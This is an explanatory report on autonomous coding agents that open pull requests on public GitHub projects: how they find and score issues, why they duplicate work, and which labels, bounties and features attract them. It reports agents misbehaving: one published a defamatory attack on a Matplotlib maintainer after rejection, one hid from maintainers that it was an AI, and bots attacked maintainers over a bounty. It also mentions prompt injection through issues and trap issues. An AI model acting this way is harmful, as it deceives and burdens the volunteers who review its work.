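# Coding agents that act without human review: how they choose tasks and how projects keep them out

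## What an unattended coding agent is and how public projects take in work

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write and change software. An unattended coding agent submits its work to a public project before any person has looked at it. Its operator, the person or organisation that set it up and can stop it, may not be watching at the time, and the people who receive the work may know nothing about the agent or its operator. The agent counts as unattended whether or not somebody reads the change before it becomes part of the project.

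Agents can work this way because open-source projects have long accepted changes from strangers. GitHub, the most common platform for such projects, has a standard way for strangers to submit changes, and both people and programs can use it.

### From bug report to merged change

Suppose a small library for handling dates rejects 29 February in leap years. The library's code is kept in a repository, an online store that holds the project's files and the history of every change to them. A user who notices the fault opens an issue, a public entry that describes a bug, a request or a task. One of the maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the project and who are often volunteers, reads the issue and agrees that the library is wrong. Since the fix looks easy, the maintainer adds the label "good first issue", which marks a task as suitable for a newcomer. People can search for this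 label, and according to GitHub's *Encouraging helpful contributions to your project with labels*, it can also make GitHub more likely to show the issue to potential contributors.

A newcomer who wants to fix the bug cannot edit the library's repository directly because she lacks write access, the permission to change it. Instead, she makes a fork, which GitHub's *About forks* describes as a copy that she owns and that stays connected to the original. She corrects the leap-year rule in her fork and opens a pull request, a proposal to bring her change into the original project. The pull request displays the altered lines and gives everyone a place to discuss them. According to GitHub's *Creating a pull request from a fork*, she needs write access to the branch (the separate line of work) that holds her change. She has this access because she owns the fork.

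Next, continuous integration (CI) builds and tests each proposed change automatically, though it may not start at once for a newcomer. In April 2021 GitHub began to require that someone with write access approve test runs for first-time contributors (GitHub, 2021). In *Approving workflow runs from forks*, GitHub asks maintainers to inspect the proposed changes before they approve a run. A maintainer then reviews the pull request, may ask for corrections, and either merges it into the project or closes it. Working code is not enough for a merge, because maintainers also judge whether a change fits the project's conventions, design and architecture (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026, *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*).

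Most of this route needs no permission from the project. The table uses the access levels in GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, where "triage" is for people who sort issues but cannot change code. On a public repository, anyone with an account can take the steps that the table marks as needing no permission.

| Step | Access the project must grant |
|---|---|
| Read the code and the issues | None |
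| Fork the repository | None |
| Open an issue or comment on one | None |
| Open a pull request from a fork | None |
| Submit a review of someone else's pull request | None |
| Apply a label, or close another person's issue | Triage |
| Approve a newcomer's test run | Write |
| Give an approval that counts where the project requires reviews | Write |
| Merge | Write |

These are the defaults, and a project can tighten them, for instance by accepting pull requests only from its collaborators. If it hasn't, a stranger's program can open a pull request on its own. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) lists five roles of the pull request: integrating code, reviewing it, recording the reasons for it, recording who answers for it, and letting someone without write access propose a change. Unattended agents use the last of these to submit their work, and the maintainers then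 have to review it.

### A language model with a shell, a browser and an account

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop to fulfil a goal and has tools for acting on its surroundings. A program called the harness sends the model the task and a list of the tools. The model's reply can include a request to use a tool, written in a fixed format. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop stops when a reply marks the task as complete.

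To fix the leap-year bug, the model might request a search of the code for "February", then a command to open the matching file, then an edit, then a test run. If a test fails, the model receives the error message and requests another edit. Older coding assistants had no such loop and only suggested the next lines inside a programmer's editor.

An agent can do all of these steps with a shell, which runs typed commands, and some agents have little else. Others can also control a web browser or query a database. To act in public, an agent also needs access to an account on the platform, normally through a token, which is a credential that lets a program act there with a defined set of permissions. The agent can then open a pull request by running another command.

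The harness can ask a person before it carries out a request. For each tool, operators choose whether to always allow it, ask each time, or never allow it. Always allowing every tool makes the agent fully autonomous. Robbes and colleagues note that this is less risky if the agent runs in a container, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer. The container protects the operator's computer, but the agent can still send pull requests to strangers if it has a network connection and a token.

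### Three points at which a person can check

A person can check an agent's work when somebody chooses the task, before the agent submits the change, and before the project merges it. Any of these checks can be missing while the others remain.

The developer of Folio, a hobby project, encountered an agent that ran without the first two. According to *No Good First Issues*, he had labelled some issues for friends learning Python. About four minutes later an account forked the repository, and within another five minutes it opened a pull request that added 425 lines of tests. The tests called functions that did not exist in his code. He found the bot's source code, which searched for open issues labelled "good first issue", so no person had picked his. The account had forked more than 160 repositories in three days, which left little time for anyone to read the changes first. Each pull request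 included a request to review it carefully before merging, which left all of the checking to the recipient.

GitHub's own agent, Copilot, can submit work that no person has checked, though people still choose the task and review the work before it is merged. According to GitHub's instructions, assigning an issue to Copilot always creates a pull request. If a user starts from a written prompt instead, Copilot creates a branch by default, and the user can read and correct the work before opening a pull request. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* describes Copilot's pull requests as drafts that need human approval, which the developer who asked for the work cannot give.

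Some tools replace human review with review by an agent. The command-line program *brrr* takes tasks from a project's issue list, has an agent implement them and review the output, and submits a pull request before starting on the next task. Its user labels the issues and leaves it to run. The agent's review may catch mistakes, but the submission is still unattended.

It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a project skips the check before merging. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents, has what the Openclaw Newsletter calls an "automerge loop", and an editing pass prepares pull requests for it. The name suggests that software performs the merge, though a maintainer could still have approved the change beforehand. Broader evidence comes from *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), which identified a group of agent pull requests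 merged less than a minute after they opened. They were smaller than the rest, with a median of 68 changes against 104, and touched critical configuration less often (7.1% against 18.4%). A minute is too short to read much code, but the person who merged may have read it earlier, in the session with the agent, and Treude and Baltes warn that such reviews leave no trace on the pull request. The same uncertainty applies to a figure they cite from Faros AI, a vendor of developer analytics, which found 31.3% more pull requests merged without review in organisations' periods of highest AI use than in their periods of lowest use.

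A check before merging can also miss something the maintainer would have wanted to know. An agent using the name Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories within two weeks of creating its account in February 2026. According to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, maintainers merged several, including some in the widely used build tool Nx, after the code met their standards but without knowing that they were dealing with an AI system.

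### Assigned agents, self-directed agents and older bots

Who chooses the task matters to a project because it usually determines whether anyone there asked for the work. Assigning an issue on GitHub takes at least triage access, so when Copilot receives one, someone with that access has decided that an agent should try it. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) shows a typical exchange in which Copilot receives an issue and submits a patch, a human reviewer comments, and Copilot revises the patch and replies. On a public repository this still counts as unattended submission, since the first version appears before anyone has read it, but it is hardly an intrusion because the reviewer was expecting it.

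A self-directed agent looks for its own tasks, often in projects where nobody knows its operator. The catalogue Ecosyste.ms (2026) lists ContribAI as an agent that discovers repositories, analyses their code, generates fixes and submits them. Another agent, MJ Rathbun, published an attack on a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib after he rejected its code. Its operator had told it to set up timed jobs that would find repositories without the operator's help, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*. An agent can also choose its own search strategy. In *Why Good First Issues Are Usually Already Taken*, a blog post by an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model, tom (2026) describes switching from searching for the "good first issue" label to looking for small, active repositories with no competing pull requests.

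Programs were opening pull requests well before language models could write them. A familiar example is Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping a project's dependencies (the outside packages it relies on) up to date. A project turns on version updates by adding a configuration file to its repository. Dependabot then compares the versions in use with the latest releases and proposes the newer ones, by default only once a release is three days old. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates* explains that it pauses if maintainers stop responding to its pull requests. Li and colleagues describe bots of this generation as rule-based tools with fixed triggers and a narrow scope. Maintainers complained of noise and too many notifications from them. A maintainer who no longer wants Dependabot's updates can change the configuration file in the project's own repository, but a self-directed agent takes its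 instructions from an operator elsewhere, and the project may have no setting that controls it.

### Cheap to submit, slow to review

Sending a change to an open-source project used to take some effort. In GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (February 2026), Ashley Wolf, the company's director of open source programs, wrote that contributors to a project run by mailing list had to subscribe, learn its culture, format a patch correctly and explain why it mattered. This did not guarantee good work, but most people who did it had engaged with the project. The effort also shut people out, so many projects welcomed pull requests and beginner labels. Now software can generate a pull request in seconds. "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not," Wolf wrote. One of her examples was curl, a tool for transferring data, which stopped offering rewards for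 security reports after AI-generated ones multiplied, each taking hours to check.

Complaints about the imbalance are widespread. Treude and Baltes examined 50 documents about pull requests and coding agents, written when agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month. They found a shortage of review capacity in 35 of the documents, more than any other problem. Vendors wrote 22 of the 50, so the count is better evidence of industry concerns than of how overloaded projects are. The load is also very uneven. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI "slop" (low-quality generated work). They found them in only 76 repositories, and two of those had over 40% of the marked pull requests. The search relied on words in titles and labels, so it missed pull requests that maintainers closed without calling them slop.

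Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, concluded that automatic reviewers should support human reviewers rather than replace them. For 12 of the 13 tools they studied, the share of feedback that was useful rather than noise averaged below 60%. The pull requests they examined date from August 2025 or earlier, so current tools may well do better.

One person can review many agent pull requests under the right conditions. According to *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), a Perl developer had an agent work through a queue of tasks, even while he slept, and reviewed and merged 575 pull requests himself in three weeks, about 27 a day. But he was both the agent's operator and its reviewer, whereas a maintainer who gets a pull request from an unknown agent has to work out what it is for before judging whether it is right. If the agent then abandons the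 pull request, the maintainer's time is wasted, which *Early-Stage Prediction* calls an "attention tax".

Nicholas Tindle, a maintainer of the agent project AutoGPT, sees agents' contributions more favourably, as other people paying for his project's computing. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* he says that, with strict requirements in place, AutoGPT almost never receives pull requests that don't work, but now gets ones that work and don't fit its plans. Better models and stricter tests can reduce the number of broken submissions, but somebody still has to decide whether the project wants a working one, and whoever merges it has to maintain it.

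## How an unattended agent finds and selects a task

An unattended agent that chooses its own work must pick one issue from a vast number of open ones. In two designs whose settings are public, ordinary program code can do most of the filtering, using search terms and limits the operator wrote beforehand. The language model takes over once a single issue is left. The operator's settings therefore determine which projects receive a pull request, even if the operator has never heard of them.

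### From the timer to the follow-up

An unattended agent starts on a timer. The operator schedules a command to run day and night, say every 30 minutes, and the command sends a search query to the platform. On GitHub, a query can combine words with conditions, such as requiring an issue to be open or have a particular label. The platform returns a list of issues with details such as title, creation date and number of comments.

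The program discards issues that break a fixed limit, such as one on age, and ranks the rest by score. It can then look for competing work by searching pull requests for a phrase like "Fixes #12", which contributors often include so that GitHub closes issue 12 when a maintainer merges the change. This search misses pull requests that address the issue without using the phrase.

If the issue passes, the agent forks the repository, downloads the code and gives the model the task. The model requests edits and test runs, and the agent opens a pull request. Some agents come back hours later to answer comments and push corrections.

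| Step | What the operator sets beforehand | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Wake up | Interval between runs | Nothing |
| Search | Search terms, sites, number of results | Usually nothing |
| Filter | Limits on age and comments, list of excluded repositories | Usually nothing |
| Score | Points for each feature, cut-off for going ahead | Usually nothing |
| Check for competing work | What to search for, how many rivals are too many | Usually nothing |
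| Fork and edit | General rules in the prompt | Which files to read, what to change, when the work is finished |
| Submit | Account, token, template for the description | Title and description |
| Return for comments | How often to look, when to send a reminder | Replies and corrections |

Some operators set only a goal. *I'm an AI Agent Who Submitted 4 Bounty PRs in One Night* describes the agent behind sami openlife, which had $600, 30 days to start paying for itself, and a two-day-old GitHub account. Its operator gave it a token and the instruction "go make money". By the agent's account, it went to a repository with five open bounties (payments for resolving an issue) of $50 to $200 each and worked on four of them in one session. MJ Rathbun's standing orders also set only a goal.

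If an agent's search settings are fixed, anyone who finds its source code can work out which issues it will target. This is much harder when the model writes its own queries. For example, removing the "good first issue" label to avoid the agent tom would not have kept it away after tom changed its search.

### The good-first-issue bot

The bot that sent broken tests to Folio used a very simple filter to choose tasks. Folio's developer found in the bot's source code that it searched for open issues labeled "good first issue" that were at most 60 days old and had at most five comments. The label may have been meant to find easy tasks that the project wanted help with, the age limit to exclude issues the maintainers might have forgotten, and the comment limit to exclude long arguments and issues that several people already wanted to fix.

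GitHub's *How we built the good first issues feature* (2020) describes a similar system for human newcomers. It collects open issues with labels from a chosen list and gives synonyms of "good first issue" more weight than synonyms of "documentation". Within each repository, it ranks the issues mainly by that weight, with a penalty for age. A maintainer who follows the advice on helping beginners find a task also makes that task easier for the bot to find.

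Both of the bot's limits favour new issues, which have had no time to collect comments. Folio's issues were most likely to qualify in the minutes after their owner labelled them, which is when the bot arrived. A timer that fires every 30 minutes would give an average wait of 15 minutes, but Folio's wait was four, so either this bot ran more often or the short wait was chance. The bot made 160-odd forks in three days, an average of about one every 27 minutes.

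None of the three settings concerns the project itself, such as its size, its purpose, or whether its owner wants help from strangers. They cover competing pull requests only if rivals leave comments.

The bot used the model only after selecting the issue, and the model seems to have read little of the code. Folio handles its database through an intermediate object that the developer designed. The submitted tests opened a database cursor directly, as beginners' tutorials do, and would have failed on the first run. A better model might well have written tests that passed, but the bot would still have chosen the same issue.

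### The bounty-hunting system

A hobbyist, zk0x, built a more elaborate selector to earn money from bounties. The description of the system and its results come only from zk0x. *I Built an AI Agent That Hunts GitHub Bounties 24/7* describes seven components under one scheduler. Some of them look for work and write code, while another publishes articles about the project. A separate post, *I Let an AI Agent Control My GitHub Account for 72 Hours*, gives the command that started a run in May 2026: "Start the bounty hunter. Run 24/7. Earn money. Don't stop." After that, the agent needed no human approval.

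Every 30 minutes, the system searches for paid tasks using queries from a rotating set of six. The queries search for the word "bounty", the word "reward", a dollar sign with "fix", "good first issue" with "bounty", "help wanted" with "bounty", and the label "bounty". Projects advertise payments in different ways, and each query finds some tasks that the others miss.

**Competition score.** The system rates an issue as low competition and urgent if it has fewer than three comments and fewer than five reactions (the emoji responses under a post). It rates any other issue with fewer than ten comments as medium competition and "worth trying", and skips issues with ten or more. zk0x also published a shorter program for readers to copy, which ignores reactions, reports only low-competition issues, and calculates each issue's age in hours without using it.

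**Scam filter.** Some repositories attract free labour with bounties that they never pay. One that zk0x came across had 21 open pull requests from different hunters, no merges in its history, and no code apart from a README file. The filter looks for six warning signs and rejects a repository that shows at least three:

- fewer than five stars (the bookmarks by which GitHub users mark projects they like)
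- more than 50 open issues
- no merged pull requests
- "bounty" in the repository's name
- a creation date after 1 January 2026
- no description

A legitimate hobby project that started this spring, with two stars and no merges yet, also shows three of these signs. An agent using the filter would skip it, though the filter isn't meant to protect the project's owner.

The searches also turn up issues written to trap agents. In a second post, zk0x describes one that offered agents a huge bounty for adding a crab emoji to a README but told human readers not to do it. The system once submitted a pull request to an issue like this. Its builder has since added a check for traps and advises others to read the whole issue first.

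**Reading and editing.** After selecting an issue, the system clones the repository and spends two or three minutes reading its structure, the last 20 commits, the tests, the CI configuration and the contributing guide. The model can first see the project's written rules at this step, too late to affect the selection. A rule in the contributing guide can still stop the submission if the model follows it. The prompt includes instructions to match the existing style, write tests, and fix only what the issue describes.

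Every six hours, another component checks for reviews and responds to comments. The version in the second post also answers automated reviewers, updates the branch when the project's code changes, and reminds maintainers after two days without a response.

The system scanned more than 2,500 issues and found about 180 distinct bounties, of which about 45 had little competition. It attempted 12, or roughly one in 200 of the issues scanned, and submitted 8 pull requests. Maintainers merged one, six were rejected, and one was still open when the post appeared. The system earned nothing in more than 100 hours of operation.

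zk0x lists eight reasons for the six rejections, so some pull requests may have had two. Two were for tasks that the project had reserved for job interviews, and two lost to a competitor who submitted first. The others were an issue already assigned to somebody, an inactive maintainer, a scam repository and a mismatch in code style. Only the last concerns the code, and the other seven are faults in the choice of task. The shorter program shows how such a fault can arise: it asks GitHub for each issue's title, labels, comments and creation date, but not for the person assigned to it.

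The second post reports more than 84 pull requests, 26 merges and over $500 in bounties and tokens, but these figures should be treated with some caution. The two posts may cover different periods, but the second also credits the best repository with more than 30 merges, which exceeds its own total of 26. The published rules are better evidence than the results, though the code that ran may have differed from the published code.

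### One issue through both filters

Suppose the leap-year bug has the label "good first issue", is ten days old, and has two comments and no reactions. The maintainer has added a line offering a $50 bounty, and the rest of the text contains none of the bounty hunter's search words. Each row of the table changes only one thing about this issue.

| Change | Good-first-issue bot | Bounty hunter |
|---|---|---|
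| None | Accepts | Low competition, urgent |
| Remove the "good first issue" label | Never finds it | Low competition, urgent |
| Remove the bounty offer | Accepts | Never finds it |
| Age of 61 days | Rejects | Low competition, if the search still returns it |
| Four comments | Accepts | Medium, worth trying |
| Six comments | Rejects | Medium, worth trying |
| Ten comments | Rejects | Skips |

The bounty hunter has no age limit, but an issue's age can still affect whether it is chosen. In the shorter program, each query fetches the 50 newest matches, so an old issue drops off the list as new ones arrive. Age can also make an issue more attractive. zk0x came to prefer issues where someone else's pull request had been inactive for more than 14 days, assuming that the rival had given up and the maintainer still wanted the fix. The good-first-issue bot would reject many of these as too old.

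The second post replaces the competition score with a sum of points. A repository gets 10 points for more than 100 stars, 20 for more than 1,000 and 30 for more than 10,000. The type of payment adds between 5 and 25 points. Having no competing pull requests adds 25, one or two add 15, three to nine add 5, and ten or more subtract 10. A missing licence subtracts 50, and the system rejects blacklisted repositories and suspected traps whatever their score. The system proceeds by itself if the total is above 40, waits for a person if it is from 20 to 39, and skips the issue if it is below 20.

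If the date library has 400 stars and a valid licence, the leap-year bug scores 55: 10 for the stars, 20 for a direct payment in dollars and 25 for having no rivals. At that score, the agent starts without anyone seeing the task first. With one or two rivals, the score drops to 45 and the agent still goes ahead. With three, it drops to 35 and the agent needs approval to start. If there are no rivals but also no bounty, payment adds only 5 points and the total is exactly 40, which is in none of the published bands. The label, the age and the number of comments no longer affect the score.

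In a project with more than 10,000 stars, the same $50 bug scores 55 even when nine other pull requests are already open, because the star count outweighs the competing pull requests. The score doesn't measure how hard the task is or whether the maintainers want a stranger to do it.

### Several agents on the same issue

Agents with similar settings tend to choose the same issue, because the same query returns the same list and the same scoring method ranks the same issue first. Checking for competing work only partly prevents duplicates, because it finds open pull requests but not fixes that other agents are still writing. Suppose one agent checks at 12:00 and submits at 12:20, while another checks at 12:10 and submits at 12:30. Neither finds a competing pull request, so the maintainer gets two fixes. A second check just before submission would have caught this duplicate, but not one from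 two agents that finish in the same minute.

Agents can duplicate each other's work even when they communicate. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared notes and a record of finished attempts while working on a task involving the XML parser Expat. One submitted a change that rejects duplicate attribute names, and two minutes later the other submitted its own version, for the same score. The second agent then posted a note claiming its next piece of work, but both agents still added the same four error codes. The first agent could learn of the claim only by rereading the right note. These agents belonged to one system and had a shared place to leave messages, which agents run by strangers on GitHub mostly lack.

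Agents' pull requests on public projects often overlap in time. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agent products in 2,807 repositories, from December 2024 to July 2025. They counted two pull requests as concurrent if both were open in the same repository at the same time. By this measure, 79.4% of the pull requests overlapped with at least one other agent pull request, and 40.2% of the repositories had at least one overlapping pair.

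The 580,913 overlapping pairs of pull requests are weak evidence that agents compete with each other. In 99.5% of the pairs, both pull requests came from the same product, for example from two sessions of OpenAI's Codex, and a developer may have started both on purpose. Ten repositories held 91.4% of the pairs. Codex made about two thirds of the pull requests, and maintainers merged 82.6% of its submissions, which suggests that many came from people working on their own projects.

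Xu and colleagues also tested whether concurrent changes conflict. They used Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, to try to combine one pair of changes from each of 747 repositories. Git reports a conflict when, for example, both changes alter the same lines or one deletes a file that the other edits. Among the pairs they could test, 19.8% of those from the same product conflicted (119 of 601), compared with 41.7% of those from different products (48 of 115).

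The gap between those two rates may not be real. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) reanalyzed the data by comparing pairs within the same 60 repositories. The rates were 28.3% and 43.3%, a difference that chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.078). Changes may simply collide more often in projects that attract several products. Neither result shows that agents from different companies interfere with each other more than copies of the same agent do.

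Merge conflicts are also an imperfect sign of duplicated work. Two corrections to the leap-year rule would probably conflict, since both change the same line. But if two agents wrote tests for the rule in files with different names, Git would merge both without a conflict, although the project needed only one set. A fix for an unrelated fault on a neighbouring line could conflict without duplicating anything. The figure that most suggests duplication is the 15.1% of conflicts that arose because both changes had created the same file with different contents, as one would expect when two agents supply the same missing piece.

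Maintainers' explanations give more direct evidence. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) read 600 rejected pull requests from the same collection to find out why they had failed. In 142 cases (23%), a maintainer pointed to another pull request that already made the same change. Duplication was the most common reason for rejection among pull requests that had received real human attention. Another 228 had received none, and these may include duplicates that nobody noted.

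However, the competing change in these 142 cases could be a person's rather than another agent's, and one maintainer closed a pull request because another had combined several related changes. The researchers also balanced their sample across the five products, so 23% is not the share among all rejected agent pull requests. In its review of earlier work, *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a similar finding, that agents' work most often went unmerged because tests failed or another pull request had already resolved the issue.

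Bounties seem to attract the most duplicate submissions, though the evidence comes from a participant. zk0x reports between 8 and 158 attempts by agents within hours of a new bounty on a popular repository, and cases where more than 15 agents sent nearly identical pull requests within the same hour. The money gives agents a reason to work faster, which leaves less time for one submission to become visible before the next arrives. Agents that revive abandoned work also create duplicates, because they send a new pull request for an issue that already has one.

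A shared list of claimed tasks can prevent most duplicated work if every agent uses it. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) gave concurrent agents a common log for claiming and dividing tasks. The share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to 0%, and useful output more than tripled. Open-source projects have a rough equivalent when a maintainer assigns an issue to one contributor. This works only if agents check the assignment, and the bounty hunter lost at least one task because it overlooked one.

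### Scheduled and suggested tasks in commercial products

The large AI companies also sell agents that start work on a schedule. In the standard setup, the user names the repository, and the agent looks for work there or carries out a task the user has described, rather than searching for strangers' issues.

Jules, Google's coding agent, came closest to choosing its own tasks. According to Google's *Suggested Tasks*, an owner can switch on "Proactivity" for up to five repositories. Jules then scans them for TODO comments, which programmers leave in code to mark unfinished work, and proposes fixes. It starts on a fix only when the owner approves it by clicking a button. Google's *Scheduled Tasks* describes another feature, in which the owner writes a prompt once and Jules runs it daily or weekly. With one template, Jules tries to make the codebase faster one optimisation at a time and chooses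 each change itself.

Google is shutting down Jules. TechRadar's *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent* reports that users have until 11 November 2027 to finish their sessions, after which existing projects become read-only. Many of its tools are due to continue in Antigravity, where Google now concentrates its coding agents.

OpenAI's Codex can also run on a schedule. It does the work at the set time and presents the result for the user to review (OpenAI, *Automations*, 2026), so the person who asked for the work is the first to see it. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, findings go to a "Triage" inbox in the Codex app, and one automation can cover several projects.

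Anthropic's Claude Code has scheduled tasks, formerly called routines, which are still a research preview. The user selects one or more repositories, writes a prompt, and chooses what starts a run: a schedule, a signal from another program, or a GitHub event such as a new pull request. Scheduled runs can happen at most once an hour. Anthropic gives the example of a weekly task that checks recently merged changes, finds outdated documentation, and opens pull requests for an editor to review.

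By default, a classifier replaces most of the approval prompts in such a run. The classifier is a separate model that allows or blocks actions. Claude puts its changes on branches whose names begin with "claude/" unless the prompt directs otherwise. The commits and pull requests carry the user's GitHub name, so a project that receives one would see the name of a familiar colleague. If the repository is public, the pull request can appear before anyone has read it.

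Copilot's version, called automations, arrived in June 2026. A user with write access can set an automation to run hourly, daily or weekly, or when someone opens an issue, opens a pull request or adds commits to a pull request. GitHub added comments as a trigger in August (GitHub, 2026). Each automation can act only in the repository where the user created it. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* says the feature is available only in private and internal repositories. The launch notice, GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), said support for public repositories was coming soon.

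Automations ignore events from people without write access unless the owner changes that setting. GitHub does this to guard against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions for the model in text it will read, such as an issue. Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, so an owner who lifted the restriction there would let any stranger trigger the agent.

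## Which features of a repository attract agents

Maintainers who receive unwanted pull requests from agents often suspect that a visible feature of their project attracted the agents, such as a label, a bounty, its popularity or its programming language. An agent's published code or settings can show that it looks for such a feature. Agents and their operators also describe how they choose projects, though usually nobody else has checked these accounts. Maintainers can see which pull requests arrive and how fast, but can seldom tell why. One of the most detailed lists of features that attract agents was written as a joke, and much of the remaining material is opinion.

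### A satirical guide and an agent's reply

*How to Attract AI Bots to Your Open Source Project*, a satirical guide published on Andrew Nesbitt's blog in March 2026, advises maintainers to write vague issues, keep more than 200 of them open, delete their tests and switch to JavaScript. Nesbitt had complained on Mastodon that no AI agent ever sent him a pull request. In response, Mauro Pompilio had Claude write the guide and opened a pull request to add it to the blog, which Nesbitt merged. The guide gives a "median" of 4.7 AI pull requests a month for repositories with over 500 stars, and 3.8 times as many for JavaScript as for Python, but both figures are invented.

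*An Actual AI Bot Responds* (Bob, 2026) is a serious reply from an autonomous agent built on the software framework gptme. Bob says it has opened more than 200 pull requests in at least 12 repositories, and it confirms two of the jokes. It sorts repositories by their number of open issues when it looks for work, and it usually skips the contributing guide, CONTRIBUTING.md, because its software automatically loads only AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, two files of instructions for agents. Bob rejects the advice to delete tests and write vague issues, because it does better with tests to run and a clear description to follow. Tests may explain why Bob succeeds in a project, but it finds projects by their number of open issues.

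Three other agents have public descriptions of how they search. *dogood* (danielalanbates) describes an agent that fixes bugs in popular projects and once submitted 127 pull requests in a day. *ContribAI* (tang-vu, 2026) describes the agent of that name, and *Autonomous Bounty Hunter Agent* (xyaz1313) describes one that looks for paid tasks every two hours. The table shows which features each description mentions, with a dash for any it omits.

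| Feature | dogood | ContribAI | Autonomous Bounty Hunter Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and search words | Avoids "good first issue" | – | Searches for "bounty" and "help wanted" |
| Stars | At least 1,000 in the example; stars and forks make up 20% of the score | 100 to 5,000 in the example | – |
| Language | Supports seven | Five in the example, 15 by default | Searches for Python; scores Python, JavaScript and TypeScript as matches |
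| Backlog | Open issues per contributor, 25% of the score | – | – |
| Project documents | Contributing guide, code of conduct and issue templates, 25% of the score | – | – |
| Rules against AI | Checks for them | Checks for them | – |

A project with 8,000 stars would pass dogood's example setting and fail ContribAI's, so a feature that attracts one agent can exclude another.

### Newcomer and help-wanted labels

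The label "good first issue" suggests that a task is small, and it gives an agent an exact phrase to search for. The code of the bot that visited Folio includes a search for this label. Folio's developer also found several websites that collect issues with the label across GitHub, and *No Good First Issues* suggests that bots use these lists too. In an example from tom, an issue in a Python toolkit appeared at 9 a.m. and had four competing pull requests by noon, though some or all of the competitors may have been people.

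The map editor iD is one of two projects that noticed a difference after changing their labels. In an OpenStreetMap discussion, *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, an iD developer describes renaming the "good first issue" label to "new contributor opportunity". Newcomers had been taking these issues within hours, and at least one website had turned completing them into a game. After the change, contributors took up fewer of them. The two labels mean the same thing, so the exact wording probably mattered. However, the people playing the game may account for much of the drop, and the developer gives no counts.

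The other project is Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network. *Remove good first issues label and template* (achow101, 2026) reports that the label had attracted AI slop and that removing it "seems to have reduced the amount". It also gives no numbers, and the slop could have declined for some other reason.

The "good first issue" label also keeps some agents away. The agent dogood leaves these tasks to human newcomers. LLVM's *Add note about AI tools in good-first-issue text* bars contributors to the compiler project from using AI tools on such issues. Only agents that follow the rule stay away, so the label may leave a project with the worse-behaved ones.

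In *What does it mean to be a project that is welcoming*, a discussion on a forum for developers of scientific Python software, one participant suggests using a similar label that the websites that collect labelled issues don't pick up. iD's experience supports this suggestion, although an operator could add the new label to a search in seconds.

There is less evidence about the "help wanted" label. xyaz1313's agent searches for the phrase as ordinary text, so removing the label would not hide an issue that contains those words.

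### Bounties

A bounty gives someone a reason to run an agent, and both zk0x's and xyaz1313's agents search for the word "bounty". Archestra, a company with an open-source AI platform, offered $900 for a new feature, and the issue grew to 253 comments. *Let's talk about AI slop* (Iskhakov, 2026) reports that serious contributors came first, followed by bots that posted pointless plans and attacked the maintainers. The bots then spread to the rest of the repository. Another issue, which asked for support for the AI provider x.ai, received 27 pull requests, most from contributors who had not tried to test their work.

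marchantdev, in *Bot Farms and Dead Repos*, examined bounties on the listing site Algora. Those on well-known security tools such as nuclei and httpx had competing pull requests within hours, and sometimes within minutes. But since these projects are famous as well as paying, their fame may account for some of the rush.

Fake bounties attract agents too. Anand's *bounty hunting agent ecosystem 2* describes OpenAgents, a repository that offered up to $9,000 for a fix but told human readers that the rewards were symbolic. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence, which had passed 5,500 in this repository by late June 2026. That figure overstates how many agents came, because the repository's software closes pull requests and asks for a new attempt within two hours. Money was not the only thing used to attract agents, as the contributing guide also contains hidden text welcoming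 them.

In a social-media post, eltociear reports sampling 400 of the 4,109 open issues labelled "bounty". The sampled issues offered $873,712 in total, but 99% of that was in one repository that had posted about 160 nearly identical issues in a day. Another 13 issues offered the remaining $8,612. An agent that ranked these issues by reward would start with the repository least likely to pay.

Some agents check whether a project is merging contributions. Anand found one that opened two pull requests in a project called Lux and then closed both, with a note that the project had merged nothing since May 2025.

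### Stars and programming language

Stars can help an agent avoid abandoned projects, and a merged change in a famous project is better publicity for the agent or its operator. dogood scores stars and forks on a logarithmic scale, so very famous projects gain only a modest advantage over fairly famous ones. ContribAI's example settings exclude projects with more than 5,000 stars, yet its list of merged work includes projects with 45,000 and 19,000. Those projects may have gained stars since, or the operator may have used other settings.

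tom's move to small repositories reflects the opposite view: in a project with around 200 stars, easy issues can remain open for weeks. Neil (2026), an open-source maintainer, suspects that many contributors simply ask Claude for a list of interesting projects, have it find problems in them and have it submit fixes. That is his opinion, but if he is right, a project could attract agents by being well known to the model, whatever its star count.

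The agent Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories in two weeks. TechNadu reported that its forks clustered around prominent TypeScript and JavaScript projects and that it sent emails offering paid services. It may have chosen famous projects because merged changes in them, such as the ones it had in Nx, are good references for selling those services. It may have selected only for fame and not for language, since many famous projects use JavaScript or TypeScript.

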